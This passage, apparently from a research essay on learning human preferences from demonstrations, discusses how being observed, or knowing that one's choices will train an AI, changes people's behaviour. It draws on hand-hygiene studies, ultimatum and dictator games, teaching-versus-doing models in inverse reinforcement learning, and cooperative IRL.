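To express this as time, suppose that cleaning takes 20 seconds and the system knows from other data that staff value each second saved at 0.05 points. The lost time is then worth 1 point, and the São Paulo figures imply that staff value clean hands at 1.88 points in the observed shifts and 0.61 in the unobserved ones. From the observed shifts, the system would conclude that staff are willing to spend 38 seconds on clean hands, when their usual behaviour suggests 12. It might then plan a tight round of visits, assuming that nobody will skip the dispenser to save time.

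Some of the São Paulo gap may have other causes, since the unobserved figure covers all 24 hours and staff may behave differently at night. The German study compared the same morning hours. Electronic counters are also a form of observation, though a less personal one, so staff could behave even worse when completely unobserved.

A low rate of dispenser use on unobserved shifts doesn't prove that staff care little about infection, either. A nurse may want to use the dispenser every time but forget when the ward is busy. The observed shifts are still the better ones to copy for a robot that has to handle patients safely.

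### Reminders, judgement, guesses and feedback

An observer may remind people of a standard they already know. This fits the German unit, where staff improved as soon as the student arrived and the improvement ended when the student left, so they must already have known what to do. A reminder doesn't require anyone to watch. In one small trial covered by McCambridge and colleagues, 11 of 123 men who completed an online questionnaire went on to have a prostate cancer test, compared with 2 of 126 who didn't complete one.

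If people also worry about what the observer will think of them, it should matter who is watching. Rahe and colleagues report that a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit, compared with the student's 70%. With λ = 1, the specialist's presence would add 0.5 to 0.9 points more than the student's. But the specialist may have scored the same behaviour more generously, and the observations came from different years. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* notes that most studies can't separate a reaction to measurement from a reaction to the researcher who will see the data.

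Another possibility is that people guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to provide it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured how large this effect could be by telling participants which answer the researchers wanted. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with someone else.

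In the weak version, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If these messages influence people at least as strongly as any hints already present in the experiment, behaviour without hints must lie between the averages of the two groups:

average when told "less" ≤ behaviour without hints ≤ average when told "more"

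The method also assumes that people want to please the researcher rather than defy them, and the experiments largely confirmed this. In the weak version, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect wasn't statistically significant for most tasks. In the strong version, where participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving more or less, the bounds averaged about 0.6 standard deviations and exceeded 1 for the most sensitive task. In a task that required effort, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20% increase in their pay incentives.

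The weak result is reassuring for ordinary experiments, where participants have to guess the purpose, but people who record demonstrations for a robot often know what is wanted. An engineer who asks an operator for smooth, successful attempts is making a request much closer to the strong version, and the same is probably true of written instructions for people paid to film their chores.

Feedback works differently, because it can change how people behave after the observer has gone. Berkhout and colleagues cite a 1974 paper by Parsons, who argued that the Hawthorne experimenters had overlooked how the consequences of the workers' performance affected their behaviour. A worker who learns that a new hand movement raises her output may keep using it. If a robot operator finds a better grip by watching a recording and uses it in the next one, a learner would be right to treat the grip as the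 operator's choice rather than a performance for the camera. In the German unit, however, years of feedback and training had not closed the gap between observed and unobserved behaviour.

### Getting used to the camera

If people soon forget about a camera, long recordings should be more trustworthy than short ones. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies with 2,586 participants. In pooled results from the studies that asked, 48% of people noticed the camera, 19% had concerns about it and 15% said they had changed their behaviour. These figures suggest that cameras affect a minority, but they are mostly self-reported, and people may not know that they acted differently.

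The few studies with objective measures disagree. Two that measured hand hygiene reached opposite conclusions. Cameras seemed to change how long doctors spent on part of a colonoscopy and how quickly people completed a visual search, but not how many mistakes staff made when putting on protective equipment. Herath and colleagues list a study of blinking among those that found no reaction to the camera, although its title states that people blink differently when they know someone is counting their blinks. Both could be true if knowing what the researcher measures matters more than the camera does.

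Six of the studies suggested that people became more comfortable and reacted less the longer they were on camera. One, from 2017, involved teenage drivers in a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers fit ordinary cars with recording equipment and let people drive as usual. All six relied on surveys or participants' comments, so they don't establish that anyone's behaviour returned to normal. They still offer some support for the assumption that Tesla's customers rarely perform for the cameras in their cars.

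Better evidence of habituation comes from a 2006 study of doctors in outpatient clinics, included in the review by McCambridge and colleagues. Patients reported 13% better care when researchers began to sit in on consultations, but the improvement had disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations. Hand hygiene may not follow the same pattern, and Purssell and colleagues found no study that had used habituation to get a baseline.

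Discarding each person's first recordings might therefore help, but it has a drawback when the task is new to them. A robot operator's early clips differ from later ones because the operator is both nervous and still learning the controls. Discarding those clips removes the effects of both, along with any cautious habits that operators drop with practice.

Some people don't seem to react to measurement. Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, gave students a red motion sensor for one week and a black one for another. They told the students that the red one measured physical activity and the black one sleep, but each measured both. Students didn't walk or exercise more when they knew that a sensor was counting their activity, and knowing that it was tracking their sleep didn't change how long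 or how well they slept. This may be because exercising more for a week takes effort, whereas using a dispenser takes a moment. Because the students wore a sensor in both weeks, the experiment could test the effect of knowing what it measured but not the effect of wearing one.

None of these studies involved people demonstrating tasks to a robot, so a figure from a hospital ward should not be applied directly to a robotics laboratory. But the experiment with the two sensors could be adapted. Operators would do the same task in two sessions, in random order. In one they would believe that the recordings would train a robot, and in the other that the engineers were only testing the controls. If they chose a careful method half the time in the controls test, detecting a teaching motive of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 250 independent recordings per condition. In practice it would take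 more, because recordings by the same person tend to be alike.

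## Bargaining games played to train an AI

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested whether people act differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

### The price of a rejection

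Responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and removes a $6 gap between the players, which is 33 cents for each dollar of inequality removed.

To write this as a reward function, let x be the responder's share of $10. Let k be the fairness weight, the number of dollars the responder would give up to shrink the gap by one dollar. For offers below $5,

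R(accept) = x − k(10 − 2x)

R(reject) = 0

A responder who always picks the option with the higher reward rejects an offer of $x when k is above x/(10 − 2x). That threshold is 0.125 for an offer of $1, 0.33 for $2, 0.75 for $3 and 2 for $4, so each rejection sets a lower limit on k and each acceptance sets an upper limit.

The value of k may reflect anger rather than a concern for fairness. According to one prominent theory, people reject low offers because the offers make them angry and they want to punish the proposer. An angry responder can make the same choices as one who values equality.

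Researchers use games to teach machines about social preferences. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players could help another chef by passing onions across a bridge. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) models people's choices in the ultimatum game and several others. If players are kinder or stricter than usual because they know they are training an AI, the learner will infer the wrong weights for their preferences.

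### Responders who train a proposer

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play 24 rounds online as responders, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

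The participants who were training the AI rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3. They accepted offers of $4 to $6 about as often as the control group did. It made no significant difference whether an offer supposedly came from an AI or from another person. (Other researchers have found that the partner matters. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games, including the ultimatum game.)

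Participants may have rejected low offers out of self-interest, so that the AI would make them better ones in the later session, when the bonus rate would be three times as high. In a second experiment, with 335 people, Treiman and colleagues therefore told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to meet the AI, and both did so more often than the control group. Both training groups also rejected more $4 offers, which hadn't happened in the first experiment.

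The team reported five more experiments in a second paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected more unfair offers when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes much the same result in a variant where no participant would ever meet the AI.

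The webcam icon might have made people feel watched, which can change behaviour on its own. In one experiment the researchers removed it, and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. They may have felt observed anyway, since they knew their choices would be used to train the AI.

### The fairness weight a learner would infer

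The 2023 paper plots acceptance rates without giving the numbers, but it reports how much each condition changed the log odds of acceptance. In the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, the log odds equal the reward for accepting minus the reward for rejecting. A learner can therefore treat the regression from the second experiment as a reward function.

In the control group, each extra dollar raised the log odds of acceptance by 2.03. Expecting to meet the AI lowered them by 1.69 for an average offer of $3.50 and made the slope steeper by 0.25. The corresponding figures for people training an AI for others were 1.55 and 0.46. (This treats the offers as dollars above or below their average. Measuring them from zero would imply that people training for others accepted $4 more often than the control group, when in fact they accepted it less.)

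One number is missing, the offer at which a typical control participant is indifferent. If it is $2.50, the control group's log odds are 2.03 × (x − 2.50). For people who expected to meet the AI, they become

2.03 − 1.69 + 2.28 × (x − 3.50)

and this is zero at x = $3.35. Putting the indifference points into k = x/(10 − 2x) gives the fairness weights.

| Group | Indifferent at | Accepts an offer of $3 | Inferred k |
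|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of training | $2.50 (assumed) | 73% | 0.50 |
| Training an AI they expected to meet | $3.35 | 31% | 1.02 |
| Training an AI for others | $3.31 | 32% | 0.98 |

A learner would infer that people in the training groups valued equality about twice as much as people in the control group did, even though the researchers had assigned everyone to a group at random. The inferred weight on equality also roughly doubles if the control group's indifference point is $2 or $3. If the researchers had standardised the offers before fitting the model, the increase would have been even larger.

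The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The same calculation for the first experiment raises k only from 0.50 to about 0.6, even though participants who expected to meet the AI received the same instructions in both experiments.

### The return session

In the 2024 study, participants came back two or three days later to play again, and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. According to GovTech, those who had trained one earlier played as they had the first time. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, though the first session had lasted only about five minutes.

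This makes it hard to correct the data with a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an engineer records people while they train an AI, records them again when they aren't training one, and subtracts the second result from the first. If people with a normal k of 0.50 show 1.02 in both sessions, the engineer will find no difference and conclude that training had no effect, and the learner will treat 1.02 as their ordinary preference. In the German hospital unit, by contrast, hand cleaning returned to its usual level as soon as the observer left, so measuring afterward worked well there.

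Measuring people beforehand is better but can still distort the results. People may repeat their earlier choices to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect, and those who have trained an AI elsewhere may already have changed their habits. A control group, chosen at random and never told about training, avoids both problems as long as few of its members have trained an AI before. A company collecting data from its users may not have such a group, because privacy rules increasingly require it to tell people about AI training and ask for their consent.

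Habit may explain the persistence, but participants could also have remembered their earlier answers, or the first session could have changed their minds about what counts as an acceptable offer. Such views seem easy to change. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, participants gradually adjusted their rejections to feedback from a "teacher" with particular preferences. Afterwards they were more willing to reject unequal splits in their own favour if the teacher had disliked such splits. If preferences change this easily, there may be no fixed baseline for the engineer to recover.

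### Intuition or deliberation

People training an AI might reject a low offer because they are thinking about the AI's future behaviour or simply because they are reacting to an unfair split. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) changed the AI's role to separate these possibilities. Participants trained an AI responder that, in a later session, would answer proposals from them or from other participants.

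This reverses the selfish incentive. Someone who accepts low offers earns more immediately and also teaches the AI to accept low offers, which lets that person earn more later if they become the proposer. Participants in all three experiments still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

The experiments are good evidence that people did not reject unfair offers in a calculated attempt to earn more. They are weaker evidence that people acted on intuition, because someone who had thought hard and decided that AI systems should resist unfair offers would also reject them.

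Research on the ordinary ultimatum game gives the intuitive explanation some support. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, people who did better on problems that require checking a tempting first answer accepted more offers. The second of its two studies had 306 participants and 20 offers of varying fairness. But a correlation between people doesn't establish what happens when one person learns that an AI is being trained.

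The team's latest paper, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), suggests that merely mentioning AI training may not be enough to change how people play. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most of them didn't read the information about how the training would work. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, reading times and changes in behaviour were similar whether the information was brief or detailed.

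Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who chooses to read such information. Either way, the difference is a problem for a learner, because a dataset from users who all clicked "agree" would mix people who changed their behaviour with people who didn't, and the average fairness weight would depend partly on how many had read the notice.

### Dictator games and dice

The tendency to train for fairness isn't universal. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used dictator games, in which one player chooses a split and the receiver can't refuse it. The 161 dictators and their receivers were recruited from a German university's student pool. Each dictator made 30 choices between two splits. A real algorithm then learned from those choices and made a 31st, which also counted for payment.

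The researchers fitted the noisy-choice model to the dictators' decisions, much as an IRL system would. Its reward is

R = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · receiver's payoff

where w can differ depending on whether the dictator has less or more than the receiver. The share of selfish choices below covers only the games in which the players' interests conflicted.

| Consequences of the algorithm's training | Selfish choices | w when behind | w when ahead |
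|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the current pair only | 66% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Also affects a future pair | 68% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Dictator also gets half the future dictator's payoff | 73% | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| Same, but may get half the future receiver's payoff instead | 48% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Current pair only, but the two payoffs may be swapped | 58% | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect future strangers made no significant difference to how selfish they were. They became clearly less selfish only when they might receive the future receiver's share themselves. This seems to conflict with the finding that responders would train a fair AI even when only others would benefit. But the algorithm learned from everyone in this experiment, so there was no comparison group whose choices didn't train it, and with about 30 dictators per condition, the experiment could easily have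 missed a modest effect. Generosity could also cost these students, who earned €13 on average, far more than it cost the ultimatum players.

Some of the apparent kindness was self-interest. When the current pair's payoffs might be swapped, a dictator who cared only about money would still benefit from a generous algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a learner unaware of the swap would infer a w of 0.25 for such a dictator. In the condition with the largest change, self-interest accounts for a w of only 0.10, but w actually rose by 0.29 when dictators were behind and 0.16 when they were ahead. These dictators also took about 14 seconds per decision, compared with 10 for those who were sure of the future dictator's share. That doesn't fit well with a snap reaction, although their more complicated rules may also explain the extra time.

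Training a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they picked one of three example datasets to train a machine that would report for them, only about half picked the honest one. With λ = 1, the inferred value of honesty over cheating falls from 2.9 to zero.

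Picking a dataset lets people profit from cheating without saying outright that they want it, which probably explains much of the fall. When people had to give written instructions, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a language model than from a human agent.

### What people do and what they endorse

The trainers' choices may reflect real preferences rather than a distortion of those shown by the control group, because the two groups' decisions have different consequences. A rejection in an ordinary game affects one stranger once, while a rejection during training may affect everyone who later deals with the AI. Similarly, a manager might ignore one unfair expense claim but object to making it company policy. On this view, the trainers' choices show what they think a proposer should offer, as opposed to what people will put up with, which is what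 the control group's choices show.

The trainers also paid for their choices, and some had nothing to gain, so their rejections are more credible than survey answers, which don't always match what people do. Most drivers roll through stop signs, according to Tesla's data, but some of them may sincerely want a robotaxi to stop.

The case for calling the behaviour a distortion starts with how little it cost. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers drew one of the 24 rounds and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Half the offers were unfair and averaged $2, so rejecting all of them cost

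½ × $2 × 5% = 5 cents

on average, and 15 cents at worst. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and that participants might not have made the same sacrifice for larger sums. Someone who gives up five cents to make an AI fairer has not shown that they would give up $500.

It is also unclear what participants meant to endorse. The researchers didn't ask about their motives or tell them how the AI would use their choices, which could have taught it to make fair offers or to maximise its own earnings. Kool told WashU that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Even people sincerely trying to teach the AI have a reason to exaggerate. A person who considers $4 acceptable but would like the AI to offer $5 may reject $4 during training, and the inferred k will then be higher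 than the one that matches their views.

Other teachers may have worse aims. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users gave up almost nothing to show what they wanted the machine to do, so the argument from endorsement seems to cover them too. Some people may withhold data altogether. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research suggesting that creators may change their behaviour when their work trains AI, and raises the question of what happens if they become less willing to share it.

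Which data is better depends on what the AI will do. The trainers' choices are more relevant for an AI that proposes splits, because the trainers were answering the question of how such an AI should treat people. The user's ordinary choices are usually the safer guide for an AI that accepts or rejects offers on the user's behalf. In the worked example, an AI that copied the trainers would accept a $3 offer only 31% of the time, while its user would have accepted it 73% of the time.

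Behavior that people sincerely endorse can still be a poor guide when others don't behave the same way. In the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* article that GovTech republished, Treiman suggests that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that copied its careful trainers and always stopped might be more dangerous than one that drove like everybody else.

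## Demonstrators who teach instead of simply acting

People who trained an AI in the ultimatum game showed a stronger concern for fairness than other players did. But people who know someone is learning from them can also keep the same values and express them more clearly. A cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken might wash their hands slowly and in full view after touching the raw meat. The cook does this for the beginner's benefit and cares about clean hands no more than usual. The designer of a system that learns from a recording of the lesson has to choose whether to treat the cook as teaching or just making dinner, and either choice can be wrong.

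### How a teacher chooses a demonstration

The chicken example comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, who built a model of teaching in three linked parts. It starts with someone who is simply doing a task, using the action-by-action version of the noisy-choice model:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterward. The probability of the whole trajectory, P_doing(τ | R), is the product of the probabilities of all its actions.

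An observer then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the trajectory to the reward function:

P_observing(R | τ) = P_doing(τ | R) · P(R) / Σ P_doing(τ | R′) · P(R′)

P(R) is the observer's belief before seeing anything, and the sum covers every candidate reward function R′. A teacher imagines this observer and favours trajectories that would lead them to the right answer:

P_showing(τ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | τ)^α

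With α at zero the teacher picks a trajectory at random, and with a very large α always picks the most informative one.

Milli and Dragan give a case simple enough to work out by hand. A person can cross a park by two equally good routes, one over the grass and one on the pavement. A robot watches to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and starts with even odds. If it is forbidden, the person always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who is simply acting takes each route half the time. After seeing the person take the pavement, the observer's belief that grass is allowed is

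(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

Seeing the person walk on the grass would raise the observer's belief that grass is allowed to 1. So when grass is allowed, a teacher with α = 1 walks on it three times as often as on the pavement, and a teacher with α = 2 walks on it nine times as often. Milli and Dragan assume a teacher who always walks on the grass when it is allowed.

### Goals and coloured tiles

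Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments. They recruited 60 participants for each and analysed data from 59 and 58 of them, respectively. In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching their moves.

When the goal was at the upper right, people who were showing tended to go up before going right, because going right first would have looked like heading for the goal at the lower right. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, those who were showing took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model hadn't predicted.

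The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round and earned points. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half just collected points, while the other half also knew that another person would watch them, apply the lesson to a different grid and add to their bonus.

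People who were just collecting points took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating the task walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back. They revisited positions 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others. The two groups earned about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. At home, such detours would take time that people want for other things, so the experiment may overstate how much they exaggerate there.

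### Copying the detours

Ho and colleagues gave both sets of human trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. The algorithm learned the true reward function better from the people who were teaching. Someone who crosses orange tiles three times when a white path is available gives strong evidence that orange is harmless, even to an algorithm that does not model teaching.

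However, the researchers helped the algorithm by not letting it assign a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people enjoy walking on orange tiles, as a learner can mistake a camera motive g for part of the reward. Few real tasks come with such a limit; nobody can tell a kitchen robot in advance that slow hand washing is worth nothing in itself.

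Behaviour cloning would copy the detours. If all the revisits happen at one tile, and the cloned policy sees only its current tile and has no memory, it has to loop with probability 1.38/2.38, or 58%, each time it reaches that tile to match an average of 1.38 loops. About one run in 15 would then contain at least five loops. A policy with a memory could reproduce the human pattern more closely, but it would still waste the extra steps when no one is watching.

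*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who only needs to demonstrate the immediate task should simply do it and let the learner copy. Detours are useful when the learner has to apply the lesson elsewhere.

### When the learner is wrong about teaching

Milli and Dragan call a learner literal if it assumes that people simply act, and pedagogic if it assumes that they teach. When someone takes the pavement, the literal learner keeps a one-third belief that grass is allowed. The pedagogic learner assumes that a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed, so its belief drops to zero. (If it expected a less determined teacher, with α = 1, the belief would drop to one fifth.)

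If the person was teaching, the grass is forbidden, and the literal learner is only less confident of this than it could be. If the person was simply acting, the grass may well be allowed, in which case the pedagogic learner is wrongly certain that it is forbidden. Later evidence can't correct this error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

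To compare the errors, score each learner by the squared gap between its belief that grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 or 0. Averaged over both possibilities, the results are:

| Person | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Simply acting | Literal | 0.17 |
| Simply acting | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds for any task in which the person and the learner share a payoff U:

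U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(acting, literal) ≥ U(acting, pedagogic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a teacher, so a literal learner can't do better with the same teacher.
2. Teaching is by definition at least as good as simply acting when the learner is literal.
3. The literal learner is by definition the best response to someone who simply acts, so a pedagogic learner can't do better with that person.

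This holds even if people teach imperfectly, as long as their teaching helps a literal learner at least as much as simply acting would.

The theorem supports literal learners less than it may seem to, because the two mismatched pairs it compares involve different people, and a designer usually chooses only the learner. For any given person, the learner that makes the right assumption about them does at least as well as the other. In the park, the pedagogic learner has the lower average error when more than 60% of people teach. The ranking does guarantee that the literal learner has the better worst case, which is a good reason to prefer it if nobody knows whether people were teaching.

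### Results with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, counting how often each picked the true reward function out of the eight. As the theorem predicts, the literal learner did better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic learner did with people who were simply acting. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This was more surprising, because the pedagogic learner should have done clearly better with them.

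The pedagogic learner's model of people came from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. It gives the teaching motive g an exact form, worth this much at each step:

κ · (learner's new belief in the true reward − its old belief)

Here κ sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. Without discounting, the bonuses over a demonstration add up to κ times the rise in the learner's belief, so a teacher has no reason to keep looping once the learner is convinced. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed this model, the pedagogic learner did better than the literal one, so the trouble with the real recordings must come from how people differ from the model.

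One explanation is that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were simply acting, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those told to teach. The other 30% may have ignored the audience or thought that an efficient route was clear enough. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

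In another model, each person switches between teaching and acting from one step to the next. The best fit for the group as a whole has everyone teaching in half of their steps, and the pedagogic learner is then still right 97% of the time. With a separate estimate for each person, its accuracy again falls to 90%. Some people taught nearly all the time and others hardly at all, so the group average hides much of the learner's error.

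Milli and Dragan acknowledge that variation can't be the whole explanation. A pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pedagogic learner the mixed model, which predicted people's steps much better, didn't improve its inferences.

A model that predicts people's actions more accurately can even be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract example, which can be restated in terms of hot drinks. Of nine people, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers fetch a teapot and one fills a kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers fill a kettle and four fetch a grinder. An accurate model predicts that coffee drinkers fill the kettle a third of the time, and an inaccurate one predicts that they do so two thirds of the time.

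Now suppose a robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular. When someone fills a kettle, the accurate model gives even odds, while the inaccurate one gives a two-thirds chance of coffee, which happens to be right. For the three people who fill a kettle, the accurate model gives their true wishes a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125, and the inaccurate one gives 4/27, or 0.148. (The paper's figure for the inaccurate model is too low because it includes one person too many.) The accurate model does worse only because the robot is wrong about how popular coffee is, and the inaccurate model's error cancels that mistake. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would also reach 0.148.

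Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving the model. They too find that small errors can be disastrous in the worst case, but they also prove that, under a smoothness condition on how behaviour depends on the reward,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average error in the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for an action can't make people less likely to choose it. The result limits how bad the inference can be. It doesn't guarantee that every improvement in the model helps, so it is compatible with what happened on the coloured tiles.

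### The case for modelling teaching

Many researchers still think that learners should expect teaching, mainly because people have good reasons to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning from a person as a two-player game. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In this game, showing the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate is a better strategy than making coffee efficiently while the robot watches.

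In the worked example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who considered only their own two items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. But suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples and the robot then makes 90 more, the total value is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If they make one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains about 4 overall. In the best joint strategy, they make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

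A literal robot that saw one of each would wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, but it would still make 50 of each, which is the best choice throughout that range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, and a robot using ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did better with instructive demonstrations than with expert ones. Both results show that teaching can help even when the robot interprets the demonstrations literally.

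Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, made the robot expect teaching as well. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants to cook one of four recipes with a robot that doesn't know which. The table compares two pairs: a literal robot with a person who acts as if it already knew the recipe, and a pedagogic robot with a person who teaches.

| Noise in the person's choices (λ) | Success, acting and literal | Success, teaching and pedagogic |
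|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| None | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it can't show how much a literal robot would have gained from a person who taught. A simpler scenario with two recipes isolates the robot's part. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps with the soup. A literal robot sees the same wait and fails to infer the recipe. All the people in these tests were simulated and followed the model that the pedagogic robot assumed, but real people in the coloured-tile task did not follow it.

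Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, paired ordinary and pedagogical teachers with literal and pragmatic learners, all of them artificial agents that stacked blocks. They scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner inferred the goal by how often it could reach goals. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15. Using a pedagogical teacher raised the score to 0.31, using a pragmatic learner raised it to 0.52, and using both raised it to 0.62. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.82.

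The 0.52 seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the improved learner differed from theirs. It had no model of the teacher and practised making its own goals recognisable from its own movements. The experiment therefore supports that kind of practice more than it supports assuming that people teach.

Tests with human learners suggest that expecting teaching helps a little. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the 464 recordings from the coloured-tile experiment and asked which colours were safe. Recordings by people who had been showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Telling viewers that the person was trying to show them the colours multiplied the odds by only 1.14. *Communication in Action* adds a simulated observer that starts out unsure whether someone is teaching and infers this along with the reward. It rated the people who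 were showing as more likely to be teaching, though Milli and Dragan's results suggest that such estimates may not improve a robot's inferences about the reward.

Another long-standing objection to cooperative IRL is that it requires too much computation, but this is becoming less important. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated interactions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had managed about ten or fewer reward parameters. For simplicity, it assumes that the person's choices depend only on the situation and the goal, so it does not model a teacher who adjusts to what the assistant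 has already understood.

### Correcting a robot that has the wrong idea

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply directly to the concern about robustness. They argue that literal robots can be impossible to correct. In their simulated example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already standing in a stack. The person's shape requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape, an L, can continue with a block at the side or on top. If the robot's initial belief in the person's shape is b, a block at the side raises it to at most

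2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. The robot then puts a block on top, which completes the L. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also completes the L, so the person can't get the shape they want either way. A pedagogic robot would interpret the side block as a deliberate signal and build the shape the person wants.

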